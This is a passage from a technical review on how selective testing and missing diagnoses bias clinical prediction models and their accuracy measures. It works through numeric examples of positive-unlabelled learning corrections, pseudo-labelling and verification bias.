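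This is disparate censorship, and Chang and colleagues say that it does not prove undertesting. Proof would require comparing patients at equal risk, which is hard when nobody knows how many untested patients are ill. In *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) came closer by matching emergency visits by Black and White patients of the same age and sex who had the same complaint and triage score (a nurse's rating of urgency).

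Matching reduced the gap in blood count testing between Black and White patients at the Boston hospital from 9.1 percentage points to 1.7, so most of the raw gap came from differences in age, sex, complaint and urgency. For troponin the gap reversed, with tests in 19.3% of Black patients' visits and 17.2% of White patients'. A second hospital, in Michigan, showed similar patterns. Nurses could have underrated the urgency of Black patients' problems, which would hide some undertesting, but leaving the triage score out of the matching gave similar results.

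Blood culture rates still differed, at 10.3% for White patients and 9.5% for Black patients. This matters because some definitions of sepsis depend on a blood culture. If doctors found sepsis cases in the same proportions as they ordered cultures, the labelling probability would be about 8% lower for Black patients. That would bias a model's scores, though far less than the fourfold difference between groups A and B. The comparison covers only people who reached an emergency department, so it leaves out those who, like the driver, rarely see a doctor.

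### Training only on tested patients

A developer can avoid false zeros by leaving untested patients out of the training file. This works if doctors decide whom to test using only information in the record, but not if they also consider something outside it, such as how ill a patient looks.

Balachandar and colleagues found a misleading pattern of this kind in UK Biobank data on breast cancer in 54,746 women aged 45 or under. Britain invites women for regular mammograms from the age of 50, so younger women who have one often have a particular reason, and their risk is much higher than that of untested women their age. When the researchers fitted their model without giving it information on how common breast cancer is, it learned that risk rises with age and then falls. This matches the results of the tested women but contradicts epidemiological evidence.

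In that example the model has one curve wrong, but training on tested patients can also reverse a whole ranking, as Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) describe in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*. This happens when the model's input shows some cases of a disease but not others. An electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, shows some heart attacks clearly, while other patients with dangerously narrowed arteries have a normal ECG. Doctors still send many of these patients for testing because of their symptoms or blood results, which a model that reads only ECGs doesn't receive.

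In a hypothetical group of 2,000 emergency patients, 1,000 have normal ECGs and 1,000 have abnormal ones. Each group includes 50 people with heart disease that an ECG cannot detect. The abnormal group also includes 200 people with heart disease that shows up on an ECG. Doctors test 90% of the patients with abnormal ECGs. Among those with normal ECGs, they test 45 of the 50 who have heart disease, because these patients have worrying symptoms, but only 45 of the other 950.

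| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 250 of 1,000 (25%) |
| Tested patients with the disease | 45 of 90 (**50%**) | 225 of 900 (**25%**) |
| Untested patients with the disease | 5 of 910 (**0.5%**) | 25 of 100 (**25%**) |

A model trained on the tested patients learns that a normal ECG means a 50% risk and an abnormal one a 25% risk, which is accurate for those patients. Among untested patients, however, people with normal ECGs are the safest, and the model ranks them as the highest risk.

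Schubert and colleagues derive the effect from Bayes' rule. Let a be the chance that doctors test a patient who has the invisible disease, and b the chance that they test someone with the same ECG who does not have it. Among tested patients with that ECG,

odds of invisible disease = odds in the population × a / b

Among untested patients the multiplier is (1 − a) / (1 − b). For a normal ECG in the example, a is 0.9 and b is 45/950, so a / b is 19 and the odds among tested patients rise from 1 to 19 to even. For an abnormal ECG, a and b are both 0.9, so the odds stay the same. The ECG is unrelated to invisible disease in the population, but a normal ECG becomes a sign of it among tested patients. Epidemiologists call this collider bias.

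The ranking flips if this false signal outweighs the true one. Among tested patients in the example, invisible disease is 45 percentage points more common with a normal ECG (50% against 5%), while visible disease is only 20 points more common with an abnormal one. The better doctors are at spotting invisible cases among people with normal ECGs, the larger a / b becomes and the more misleading their test results are as training data.

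Schubert and colleagues simulated the mechanism with 70% of cases invisible to the model. They varied testing from random, with half of all patients tested, to fully targeted, with doctors testing 90% of patients who had a warning sign missing from the model's inputs. They calculated the ideal scores directly from the known probabilities, so a shortage of data or poor training could not explain the errors. A little targeting slightly improved the ranking of untested patients, because it removed invisible cases that no model could have ranked. Just over halfway to full targeting, the AUC among untested patients dropped below 0.5, and at full targeting it was 0.38. The AUC of a score for the visible disease alone stayed above 0.5.

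They also varied the share of invisible cases while keeping testing fully targeted. The AUC dropped below 0.5 once about 35 to 40% of cases were invisible. Neither targeted testing nor invisible disease reversed the ranking on its own.

### Heart disease in untested patients

The real data are about acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart muscle. The definitive test is catheterization, in which a doctor passes a thin tube to the coronary arteries, injects dye and looks for blockages on an X-ray. It is invasive and expensive, so few emergency patients have it. Schubert and colleagues used an American teaching hospital's records of 2,437 emergency visits followed by catheterization within ten days and 65,854 followed by neither catheterization nor a stress test.

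They took three large neural networks that other researchers had trained on ECGs and trained them further to predict which catheterized patients would have revascularization (a stent or bypass surgery to restore blood flow). The three models had AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770 for this task among catheterized patients, but 0.381 to 0.478 for major cardiac events within 30 days among untested patients. All three also tended to give lower scores to untested patients who died within 30 days than to those who survived.

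The two sets of AUCs measure different outcomes. Nobody can have a stent without catheterization, so the outcome for untested patients was cardiac events instead of revascularization. Cardiac events are an imperfect proxy for missed disease, because many missed blockages do not cause an event within a month and some events have other causes. Both the patients and the outcome differ between the two sets, so the figures for these three models cannot be used to determine how much each difference contributed to the fall in AUC.

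To help separate them, Schubert and colleagues ran a second experiment. They trained models on ECGs from a hospital in Chongqing, China, where every patient in the dataset had an X-ray examination of the coronary arteries. They trained each model to recognise a different form of the disease, then applied all the models to the American patients. STEMI is a heart attack defined by a characteristic ECG pattern, and NSTEMI is one without that pattern. Occlusion heart attacks, in which an artery is almost or completely blocked, overlap with both. Unstable angina is a shortage of blood to the heart without detectable muscle damage, and the ECG can be normal.

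| Model trained to recognise | Revascularization, catheterized | Cardiac events, catheterized | Cardiac events, untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion heart attack | 0.636 | 0.633 | 0.709 |
| STEMI | 0.638 | 0.633 | 0.693 |
| NSTEMI | 0.626 | 0.613 | 0.680 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.687 | 0.573 | 0.517 |
| Unstable angina | 0.486 | 0.402 | 0.310 |

The models trained on heart attack types that show in the ECG kept AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709 among untested patients. NSTEMI fits this explanation less well than the other two types because it can occur with a normal ECG, but its model did almost as well. The unstable angina model ranked patients backwards. Among untested patients, 34.3% of the tenth with the lowest scores had a cardiac event, compared with 5.7% of the tenth with the highest. The model for any acute coronary syndrome had learned both patterns. Events were common among patients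 with its lowest and highest scores, and its ranking was close to useless. A developer who tested these models only on catheterized patients, with revascularization as the outcome, would have chosen the acute coronary syndrome model because it had the highest AUC in that test.

When the same outcome was used for both groups of patients, the unstable angina model scored below 0.5 among the catheterized, at 0.402. Part of its reversal was therefore already present in tested patients. The model had learned to distinguish angina from both heart attacks and healthy arteries, so a high score may partly have indicated undamaged heart muscle. Catheterized patients also get treatment that affects their later outcomes, which makes the two columns of cardiac events hard to compare exactly. The heart data fit the proposed mechanism well, but the simulation is clearer evidence that selective testing and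 invisible cases together can produce a reversal.

Models that learn from test results can also be useful for untested patients. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) trained a model on emergency records to predict the results of heart tests. The untested patients it scored as high-risk later had cardiac events at rates above the thresholds in clinical guidelines. High-risk patients who arrived on shifts when staff tested more were about a third less likely to die in the following year. The model used most of the information in the hospital's records, which probably left fewer cases invisible than an ECG alone would.

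The model's risk estimates were still too high. The training records lacked ECGs, but Mullainathan and Obermeyer had them for some patients. When they added the ECGs, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of those patients and for every one of the highest-risk untested patients. The doctors had seen those ECGs and presumably found many of them reassuring.

### Counting untested patients as negative or leaving them out

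The two approaches fail under different conditions. Suppose that doctors tested 800 people in group A and 200 in group B, choosing at random within each group. They would find about 80 and 20 cases, as in the example. A model trained only on tested patients would correctly estimate the risk at 10% in both groups, while counting the untested as negative would give 8% and 2%. For the ECG patients, counting the untested as negative gives a risk of 4.5% for a normal ECG and 22.5% for an abnormal one, close to the true 5% and 25%, while training only on tested patients gives 50% and 25%.

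The simulations in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* resemble the case of groups A and B. A quarter of the patients were tested, selected only on recorded features and group membership. Across many simulated diseases, training only on tested patients gave a median AUC of 0.815, compared with 0.657 when untested patients were counted as negative. The main comparison favoured the tested-only model in two ways, because the simulated doctors had no hidden information and tested the higher-risk group half as often as the other. On hospital sepsis records with simulated testing rules, the tested-only model ranked patients less accurately than a method that also used untested patients. On the breast cancer data, Balachandar and colleagues found that the two simple approaches gave either implausible age trends or worse predictions than a model that accounted for testing.

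Real doctors test people who come in often and people who look ill, but the record may show only the visits. Counting untested patients as negative gives a man with the driver's record too low a score, because doctors have found so few of the cases among men like him. Training only on tested patients will probably give him too high a score, because most of the few similar men who were tested had symptoms or some other reason for the test.

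## Corrections for selective testing and what they assume

The obvious repair for unequal testing is to let the labelling probability, c(x), differ between kinds of record. Elkan and Noto's equation then becomes

P(s = 1 | x) = P(y = 1 | x) × c(x)

A team can use its own records to estimate the left-hand side, but not the two separate factors on the right. Suppose chronic kidney disease is recorded for 12% of patients with diabetes and 3% of patients without diabetes. Either of the two situations in the table would produce these records.

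| | Patients with diabetes | Patients without diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease on record | 12% | 3% |
| Unequal recording: risk × c(x) | 15% × 80% | 15% × 20% |
| Equal recording: risk × c(x) | 16% × 75% | 4% × 75% |
| Undiagnosed cases per 1,000 if recording is unequal | 30 | **120** |
| Undiagnosed cases per 1,000 if recording is equal | 40 | **10** |

Among patients without diabetes, a common disease that doctors mostly miss can produce the same records as a rare one that they mostly record. A clinic looking for undiagnosed cases should start with these patients if recording is unequal between the two groups, and with diabetic patients if it is equal. More records would make the 12% and 3% figures more precise but would not show whether recording is equal.

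Weng and Engelhard (2026) point out in *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* that a program can even swap the two factors without fitting the data any worse. They simulated 4,000 people in whom two features determined the disease and two others determined how soon it was diagnosed. Logistic regression trained on the labels alone had an AUC of 0.81. A method that estimated both factors from all four features averaged only 0.57, because the part meant to estimate labelling had learned the disease risk instead. When the researchers specified which features governed labelling, the same method reached 0.90, as good as a model trained on everyone's true disease status.

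### Naming the features that affect labelling

Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) proposed that method in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*. They assume that labelling depends only on features that the team names in advance. The other features may predict the disease, but they must not affect which people with the disease get a label.

For example, if labelling depends only on how often patients visit, everyone with the disease who visits equally often has the same c. The team can group patients by number of visits and use a constant-labelling method within each group. It still needs a way to estimate c in each group, such as a kind of record that makes the disease certain. In the kidney example, this might be a record of polycystic kidneys, an inherited disorder. If 20% of the patients with this disorder but without diabetes had a kidney disease label, the team would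 estimate c as 0.2 and conclude that recording was unequal. But doctors watch these patients' kidneys closely, so they probably record a larger share of these cases than of others, and the estimate would be too high.

Sorting becomes impractical with many features, so Bekker and colleagues fit a disease model and a labelling model together by expectation-maximization (EM). EM alternates between estimating the missing labels and refitting both models to those estimates. The estimate for an unlabelled patient is the risk of disease given no label, which is Elkan and Noto's w(x) with c(x) in place of c. When the disease model gives a risk of 15% and c(x) is 0.2, the estimate is 12.4%, which matches the 120 cases among 970 unlabelled patients in the table.

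On eight public datasets, the EM method ranked examples significantly better than two constant-labelling methods and better than counting unlabelled examples as negative. The researchers had used four artificial features to decide which positives to label, and they told the method which ones. The test therefore shows the gain from knowing the right features, but a hospital would find them much harder to identify. Most features that predict a disease also influence doctors, who learn to look for them. A hospital can check whether overweight patients get more blood sugar tests, but not whether weight affects testing among people with diabetes, because some of them are undiagnosed.

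### Weighting the labelled patients

A team that has estimated c(x) can correct the training file by inverse-probability weighting. A labelled patient with a c(x) of 0.2 represents 1 / 0.2 = 5 people with the disease, four of whom have no label. Training would count those four as negative. The team therefore enters the labelled patient once as a positive with weight 5 and once as a negative with weight −4, which cancels the four false negatives. Each unlabelled patient enters once, as a negative with weight 1. In general, the two weights for a labelled patient are 1 / c(x) and 1 − 1 / c(x).

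If recording is unequal in the kidney example, the 30 labelled patients per 1,000 without diabetes count as 150 positives. They also remove 120 from the 970 unlabelled patients first counted as negatives, leaving the correct 850. Bekker and colleagues prove that the average loss calculated this way is right on average if c(x) is correct. If the team used 0.75 for c(x) instead of 0.2, the 30 patients would count as only 40 positives, and if it used 0.05, they would count as 600. Estimates that are too low are especially dangerous, because a single labelled patient with an estimate of 0.01 counts as 100 positives.

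Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PUe*, make the weights less sensitive to the estimates of c(x) by dividing each one by their sum. Halving every estimate changes nothing, because only the relative sizes of the weights matter. They then use weighted averages instead of plain ones for the labelled positives in Kiryo and colleagues' subtraction formula. The team still has to supply the prevalence π.

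PUe estimates c(x) with a neural network trained to distinguish labelled from unlabelled examples. This network estimates the chance that an example is labelled, which equals c(x) only where the record makes the disease certain. Images of handwritten digits nearly meet this condition, since the image almost always makes the digit clear. A labelled patient whose medical record looked healthy, however, would get a very low estimate and therefore far too much weight.

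The results fit this concern. In a digit-recognition test where most labelled examples were of one of the five even digits, weighting raised the accuracy of Kiryo and colleagues' method from 87.8% to 92.5%. On brain images for detecting Alzheimer's disease, it raised accuracy from 69.2% to 69.4%. A hospital can check π against a survey of its own population. To check c(x), it would have to test unlabelled patients of each kind or use outside data such as UK Biobank's blood tests.

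### Assuming a pattern in the labelling

A team that doesn't know which features affect labelling can assume a pattern instead. PUe's paper discusses two such assumptions from earlier work and describes both as too strict. The first is that the records completely separate people with the disease from people without it. The second is that c(x) is proportional to risk, so that c(x) = k × P(y = 1 | x), and that some records make the disease certain. The share of patients with a label is then k times the square of the risk, and k is the labelled share among patients whose records make the disease certain. If k were 0.75, the labelled shares of 12% and 3% in the kidney records would imply risks of 40% with diabetes and 20% without it, a third pair of estimates from the same data.

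Proportional labelling is plausible for a disease that doctors spot more easily in obvious cases. It doesn't suit the bus driver, who seldom sees a doctor even though his age and weight may put him at high risk. In *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, Teisseyre, Martens and colleagues (2025) use a labelling assumption that they show to be more general than several common ones. They report that their method predicts better and runs faster than existing methods. A hospital couldn't confirm an assumed labelling pattern from labels alone, because other patterns would fit them equally well, but it could reject one that contradicted outside figures, such as a survey that found a 15% risk in both groups.

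*Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)* (Kumar and Lambert, 2023) allows labelling rates to differ between subtypes of a disease. Its algorithm sorts the labelled patients into clusters, using the features that best distinguish labelled from unlabelled patients. It then compares each cluster with all the unlabelled patients to estimate what share of the unlabelled patients belong to that subtype, and adds up these shares to estimate the total share who have the disease.

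Each estimate is an upper limit on the share of unlabelled patients who are cases like those in a given cluster. Suppose that 40% of the labelled patients in a cluster score above 0.8, but only 4% of the unlabelled patients do. Cases like those in the cluster can then make up at most 10% of the unlabelled patients, because a larger share would put more than 4% of them above 0.8. The algorithm uses the lowest limit it finds at any score. This equals the true share only if nearly all the unlabelled patients at some score have the disease.

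The clusters matter when doctors miss one subtype more than another. For example, doctors might have labelled 100 severe and 100 mild cases, and missed 20 severe and 180 mild ones. An estimate that treats the labelled cases as one group assumes that half the missed cases are severe. It therefore stops at about 40 missed cases, because a higher total would imply more than the 20 severe cases that doctors actually missed. Estimating each cluster separately gives 20 and 180, which add up to the correct total of 200.

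PULSNAR's estimates were close to the true share in simulations with five subtypes and on six public datasets, where methods that assumed constant labelling were often wrong. Those datasets had clear subtypes because Kumar and Lambert had merged different classes, such as varieties of bean, into one positive class. Undiagnosed diabetics may not form a separate cluster. The driver differs from diagnosed patients mainly in how rarely he sees a GP, and his diabetes may be ordinary.

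The algorithm assumes that every label is correct, which a hospital can check by reviewing charts or repeating tests. It also assumes that every kind of missed case resembles some labelled case. If that is false, the algorithm undercounts cases, and the hospital could find this out only by testing unlabelled patients.

### Known prevalence and informed testing

Outside data can help answer questions that the hospital's labels can't. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) uses a survey that recorded both doctors' diabetes diagnoses and blood test results. The researchers trained a model to predict a doctor's diagnosis from age, body mass index, and race and ethnicity. Its risk estimates were wrong for each racial or ethnic group when compared with the blood tests and diagnoses together, even though group membership was one of its inputs.

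Few hospitals have blood tests for everyone, but a single outside figure, the prevalence of the disease, can help. Balachandar and colleagues gave this figure to their breast cancer model. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 women had a mammogram, that 10 of them had cancer, and that the prevalence is 2%. Then 20 of the 1,000 women have cancer, so 10 of the 900 untested women must have it, a rate of 1.1%.

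This sets the average risk of the untested women but doesn't show which of them are at higher risk. To estimate that, Balachandar and colleagues assume that doctors test according to a patient's true risk, including risk they judge from signs that never reach the record, and depart from it only because of features the researchers specify in advance. Age might be one such feature, since screening programmes start at a fixed age. With both constraints, the model's risk estimates predicted cancer diagnoses, and the testing policy it inferred matched known public health policies.

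A hospital can check a prevalence figure by testing a random sample, and it should if the figure comes from a different population. It can also ask its doctors why they order tests. But it can't confirm from its records that their other decisions follow true risk, because some of what the doctors respond to is missing from those records.

### Pseudo-labels for untested patients

If the records show who tested negative, a team can train a classifier on the tested patients and use it to label the rest. Self-training does this in rounds. In each round, the program scores the untested patients, gives a pseudo-label to those with scores close to 0 or 1, adds them to the training data and retrains the classifier.

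Early errors can reinforce themselves. Suppose the file contains 1,000 men much like the driver, and doctors tested 10 of them and found one case. The first classifier gives all 1,000 men a 10% risk, which happens to be correct. If the program treats 10% as low enough for a negative pseudo-label, it labels all 990 untested men negative, including 99 real cases. The next classifier learns from one case in 1,000 men and lowers their risk to 0.1%. It looks more certain than the first, although nobody has done another blood test.

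Soft pseudo-labels, which are probabilities instead of zeros and ones, prevent this. Each untested man gets a label of 0.1, so the one diagnosed case and the 99 expected among untested men add up to 100, and the estimated risk stays at 10%. Soft labels would also preserve a wrong estimate. If doctors had tested only men who complained of thirst, and five of the 10 had diabetes, the estimate would stay at 50%. The hospital could hide some test results and see how well the pseudo-labels matched them, but this would check the method only on the kind of patient doctors choose to test.

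Chang and Wiens, in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, add an estimate of how likely doctors were to test each patient. Their EM method has these steps:

1. Train a disease model on the tested patients, and a separate model that predicts from each patient's features and group how likely a test was. Call this chance t̂.
2. Keep the results of tested patients, and give each untested patient the disease model's score as a soft pseudo-label, q.
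3. Retrain the disease model on everyone, with the loss below.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the scores settle.

The loss for a patient whose new score is p is

loss(q, p) + q × loss(r, p × t̂)

Here r is the recorded label, which is 0 for anyone untested, and q is the test result for anyone tested. For an untested patient, the second term lowers the score, and lowers it more when doctors test similar patients more often. With a pseudo-label of 0.30, the best new score is 0.30 if t̂ is 0 but 0.23 if t̂ is 1. Lowering the scores of heavily tested kinds of patient relative to undertested ones is meant to offset the bias in the recorded labels.

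The method assumes that the recorded features are enough to predict the disease, that group membership affects testing but not the disease once those features are known, and that doctors consider nothing outside the record. Every kind of patient must also have some chance of being tested, because the method learns nothing where t̂ is 0. A hospital can use its records to look for kinds of patient that its doctors never test, but not to tell whether the doctors were also responding to unrecorded signs such as pallor or pain.

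In the main simulation, the EM method had a median AUC of 0.787, slightly below the tested-only model's 0.815 but well above the result of counting untested patients as negative. The EM method was more reliable across the simulated diseases, with a lowest AUC of 0.768 compared with 0.623 for the tested-only model. Its ranking performance also differed less between the two groups. When doctors tested very few people, no method removed much of the bias, and when they tested many, the tested-only model was good enough.

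Chang and Wiens also used hospital records of 5,301 patients, about 90% of whom had a blood culture, the test on which the sepsis definition depends. They took the recorded diagnoses as true and used simulated testing rules to hide many of them. The EM method had a median AUC of 0.620, compared with 0.593 for the best alternative. This was close to the best possible result on a hard task, since even a model trained on all the diagnoses reached only 0.633. However, the simulated rules were based only on information in the records, whereas real doctors also use information from outside them.

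### Labels from clinicians' judgement

Doctors' decisions also provide information about the patients they didn't test. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, use these decisions as labels when experts appear to agree. They train a model to predict what an expert would decide and select the cases where the prediction is nearly certain, for example at least 95% likely. Apparent agreement may reflect a single expert who handled most cases of one kind, so they also calculate how much the prediction would change if each expert's past decisions counted slightly more. If no expert has much influence, they treat the agreement as genuine and use the shared decision as the label. For all other cases, they keep the observed outcome.

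This method can supply labels for the kinds of patients doctors never test. Weighting can't, because it relies on test results from similar patients. De-Arteaga and colleagues tried the method on calls to a child maltreatment hotline, where the recorded outcome was the removal of a child from home. It improved precision (the share of flagged cases that were truly high-risk) for cases whose risk did not show in that outcome.

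The method fails when experts share an error. If every GP who sees a man like the driver for back pain leaves his blood sugar unchecked, their agreement will be perfect and the driver will get the same false zero as before. A hospital can check whether all its doctors agree, but De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that observed data alone cannot establish whether agreement means correctness. They suggest comparing decisions across demographic groups to look for warning signs.

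Another option is to ask experts to estimate the missing outcomes. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 patients who were unresponsive after a cardiac arrest. Nobody could learn whether 1,429 of them would have recovered with continued treatment, because doctors had limited life support or the patient had another fatal complication. Three to five experts read a summary of each of these cases and estimated the chance that the patient would have regained consciousness and left hospital alive.

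The researchers trained neural networks on the 1,068 known outcomes and added a penalty for disagreeing with the experts about the other patients. They also gave more weight to patients with known poor outcomes. For patients with known outcomes, the table shows the AUC and the Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome). For the rest, it shows the average distance between the predictions and the experts' estimates.

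| Network | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Distance from experts, hidden outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderate use of expert estimates | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Strong use of expert estimates | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

Using the experts' estimates hardly changed how patients were ranked, but it did change their predicted probabilities. Since 68% of the patients with known outcomes recovered, predicting a 68% chance for each of them would give a Brier score of about 0.22, which is better than the score of either network that used the experts' estimates. The experts mostly gave low chances of recovery, so pulling predictions towards their estimates also lowered the predictions for patients who recovered.

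A hospital could check its experts' judgements against the outcomes it knows. It could never do this for patients whose doctors stopped treatment early, and the experts may share the pessimism that led those doctors to stop. For undiagnosed diabetes, the hospital can still check the experts' judgements with a blood test.

### Using the stage at diagnosis

The timing of diagnoses can also help separate risk from labelling. Weng and Engelhard recommend modelling this timing when a team cannot name the features that govern labelling. This requires follow-up long enough that nearly everyone still undiagnosed at the end is free of the disease.

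*Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026) also uses the stage at which doctors find a disease. If doctors usually find it late in one group, they have probably tested that group too little. The researchers use a hidden Markov model, in which each patient is in one of three unseen states (no disease, early disease or late disease) and can only stay there or get worse. A test reveals the current state. The researchers fit the model by finding the rates of onset, progression and testing that make the recorded test histories most likely.

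The model then estimates each person's chance of being diagnosed if doctors had tested them as often as a well-monitored reference group. The researchers use these chances to assign new outcomes to undiagnosed people in less-tested groups, then train an ordinary prediction model on the revised data. This second model therefore predicts whether someone would be diagnosed under better testing, which can still miss cases.

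To separate infrequent testing from fast progression, the researchers assume that early disease becomes late disease at the same rate in everyone. They also assume that doctors test people with late disease equally often in every group and that tests make no errors. In simulations that met these assumptions, the undertested group had 34% more cases than an uncorrected model predicted, but only 1% more than the corrected model predicted. When the simulated test missed 10% of early cases and 5% of late ones, the group had 20% more cases than the corrected model predicted. When the disease progressed faster in the undertested group, the corrected model predicted too many cases.

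Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues applied the method to chronic kidney disease in 123,460 UK Biobank participants with linked GP records. Diabetes raised the odds of a urine test in any six-month period about tenfold. They estimated that after five years doctors had diagnosed 58% of all people with kidney disease, and 80% of those who also had diabetes. Among people without diabetes, there were 55% more cases than an uncorrected model predicted, but 1% more than the corrected model did.

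Those cases included the ones that the hidden Markov model had filled in. The close match shows that the prediction model reproduced the filled-in data, but no new tests confirmed that these people had kidney disease. The researchers chose White patients from less deprived areas as their reference group because they expected doctors to diagnose them soonest, but the model estimated that non-White and more deprived patients had more tests. They suggest that illnesses missing from the model may explain this.

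A hospital could repeat some tests to see how accurate they are, and could measure progression in patients it already monitors, but it has no such measurements for people with undiagnosed disease. Blood and urine tests on a random sample of undiagnosed patients without diabetes would check the model's estimates directly. In the example at the start, they would also show whether 10 or 120 cases per 1,000 were missing.

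## Measuring accuracy when most patients were never tested

Developers usually judge a classifier on a held-out test set, a part of the records that they put aside before training. This shows whether the classifier works on patients it has not learned from, but not whether the labels are right, because the diabetes team labels the held-out records with the same rule as the rest.

Missing diagnoses distort measured accuracy most in case finding, where the clinic wants to rank undiagnosed patients, all of whom are labelled 0. If the team picks the 100 highest-scoring undiagnosed patients in the test set and 15 of them have diabetes, all 100 still count as false alarms under the recorded labels.

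### What constant labelling does to the AUC

If every case has the same chance of a label, the error in the AUC is predictable. The file has no confirmed negatives, so the team compares labelled positives with unlabelled patients. Let q be the share of unlabelled patients who have the disease. In a share 1 − q of the comparisons, the unlabelled patient is free of the disease, and the labelled patient scores higher with a probability equal to the true AUC. In the other comparisons both patients have the disease. Under constant labelling they are the same kind of patient, so the labelled one scores higher half the time. Adding the two parts gives

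observed AUC = (1 − q) × true AUC + q/2

With a q of 0.1, a true AUC of 0.90 appears as 0.81 + 0.05, or 0.86, and a perfect classifier appears to have an AUC of 0.95. A team that knows q can recover the true AUC by subtracting q/2 from the apparent AUC and dividing the result by 1 − q.

Wang and colleagues, who found the one-sample mistake in published comparisons, derive this relation and conclude that a team can choose the better of two models without knowing q. The observed AUC rises whenever the true AUC rises, so the better model also has the higher observed AUC.

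Other measures are less reliable. In *Estimating classification accuracy in positive-unlabeled learning*, Ramola, Jain and Radivojac (2019) used an artificial example in which 30% of the population is positive, 10% has a label and a quarter of the labels are wrong. For each measure, they compared the best true value at any threshold with the best value obtained when unlabelled examples count as negative. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on positives and the accuracy on negatives. The Matthews correlation is the correlation between predicted and true classes.

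| Measure | True best value | Apparent best value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| F score (from 0 to 1) | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.66 | 0.22 |

The apparent accuracy of 0.90 comes from a threshold so high that the classifier flags almost nobody. This is counted as correct for the 90% of people who have no label, but the true accuracy of flagging nobody is 0.70. For balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation, unlike accuracy and the F score, the apparent and true values peak at the same threshold, so a team could still use either one to pick the right threshold.

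Ramola and colleagues found the same pattern on 14 public datasets: accuracy was too high and the other three measures were too low. When they corrected the estimates using the true share of positives among the unlabelled examples and the true share of wrong labels, they recovered the real performance almost perfectly. When they had to estimate both shares from the data, the corrected figures came out slightly too high. They recommend publishing the corrected and uncorrected figures together, as does *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*.

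### Methods tuned with labels that users lack

Published results for positive-unlabelled methods have a further weakness. Researchers usually choose a method's settings, such as how fast a network learns, by checking performance on a validation set. Wang and colleagues found that many researchers used validation sets with confirmed negatives. A hospital with only positives and unlabelled patients could not do this, and a hospital with confirmed negatives could use them for ordinary training.

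One study compared 17 methods on two sets of photographs and two of letters and digits, tuning each method with and without the true labels. Most methods lost at most a few points of accuracy when tuned without the true labels, but some lost more. On one task with small photographs, Holistic-PU reached 82% accuracy when tuned with true labels and 50%, no better than guessing, when tuned without them.

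Tuning by the observed AUC can also mislead, because the AUC doesn't depend on where the threshold is set. On the same task, a method called P3MIX-E tuned this way had a true AUC of 0.93 but an accuracy of exactly 50%. It ranked the pictures well but put nearly all of them on the same side of the threshold.

No method was best on every dataset and measure, and some of the early, simple ones did well. The datasets were small and none was clinical, so the benchmark is poor evidence about which method a hospital should use, though it is better evidence that a hospital shouldn't expect to match the published accuracy.

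### Why selective testing breaks the formula

The AUC formula is valid only if labelled positives are typical of everyone with the disease. If doctors mainly find cases among certain patients, comparing labelled positives with healthy people no longer gives the true AUC, and a labelled case no longer has an even chance of scoring higher than a missed one.

The observed AUC can be far from the true AUC, as groups A and B from the earlier example show. Each group has 1,000 patients, 100 of them with diabetes, and doctors have recorded 80 cases in group A and 20 in group B. Suppose a classifier gives everyone in group A the same high score and everyone in group B the same low score. Both groups have the same risk, so the scores don't help identify patients with diabetes, and the true AUC is 0.50 (counting ties as half). But group A contains 80% of the labelled positives and only 48% of the unlabelled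 patients, so the observed AUC is 0.66.

Correcting for constant labelling raises the AUC estimate from 0.66 to 0.67, which makes it worse. Among undiagnosed patients, the patients the clinic wants to rank, the AUC is 0.35 because most of the missed cases are in group B.

The team could not find a better formula because, as with the kidney disease records, a different population could produce the same file. If 160 people in group A and 40 in group B had diabetes, and doctors had recorded half the cases in each group, the true AUC would be 0.67.

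### Verification bias

A team whose file includes negative test results could leave out the untested patients and measure accuracy on the rest. The ECG models that failed in untested patients had looked accurate because they were evaluated this way. Medical statisticians call this error verification bias, because only some patients receive the reference test that would verify their result. Schubert and colleagues treat it as closely related to selective labels.

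Begg and Greenes published a correction for verification bias in 1983. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates the correction with an invented study in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Most people with an abnormal scan have a biopsy, the reference test, but few of the others do.

| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
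|---|---|---|
| People scanned | 100 | 400 |
| Had a biopsy | 75 | 40 |
| Biopsy found cancer | 50 (67%) | 5 (12.5%) |
| Estimated cancers among everyone scanned | **67** | **50** |
| Estimated number without cancer | **33** | **350** |

Among people who had a biopsy, the scan was abnormal for 50 of the 55 with cancer, a sensitivity of 91%. It was normal for 35 of the 60 without cancer, a specificity of 58%. The correction applies the cancer rate among biopsied people in each column to everyone in that column, which gives the last two rows. Sensitivity falls to 67 out of 117, or 57%, so the scan misses over 40% of cancers. Specificity rises to 350 out of 383, or 91%, so it raises few false alarms.

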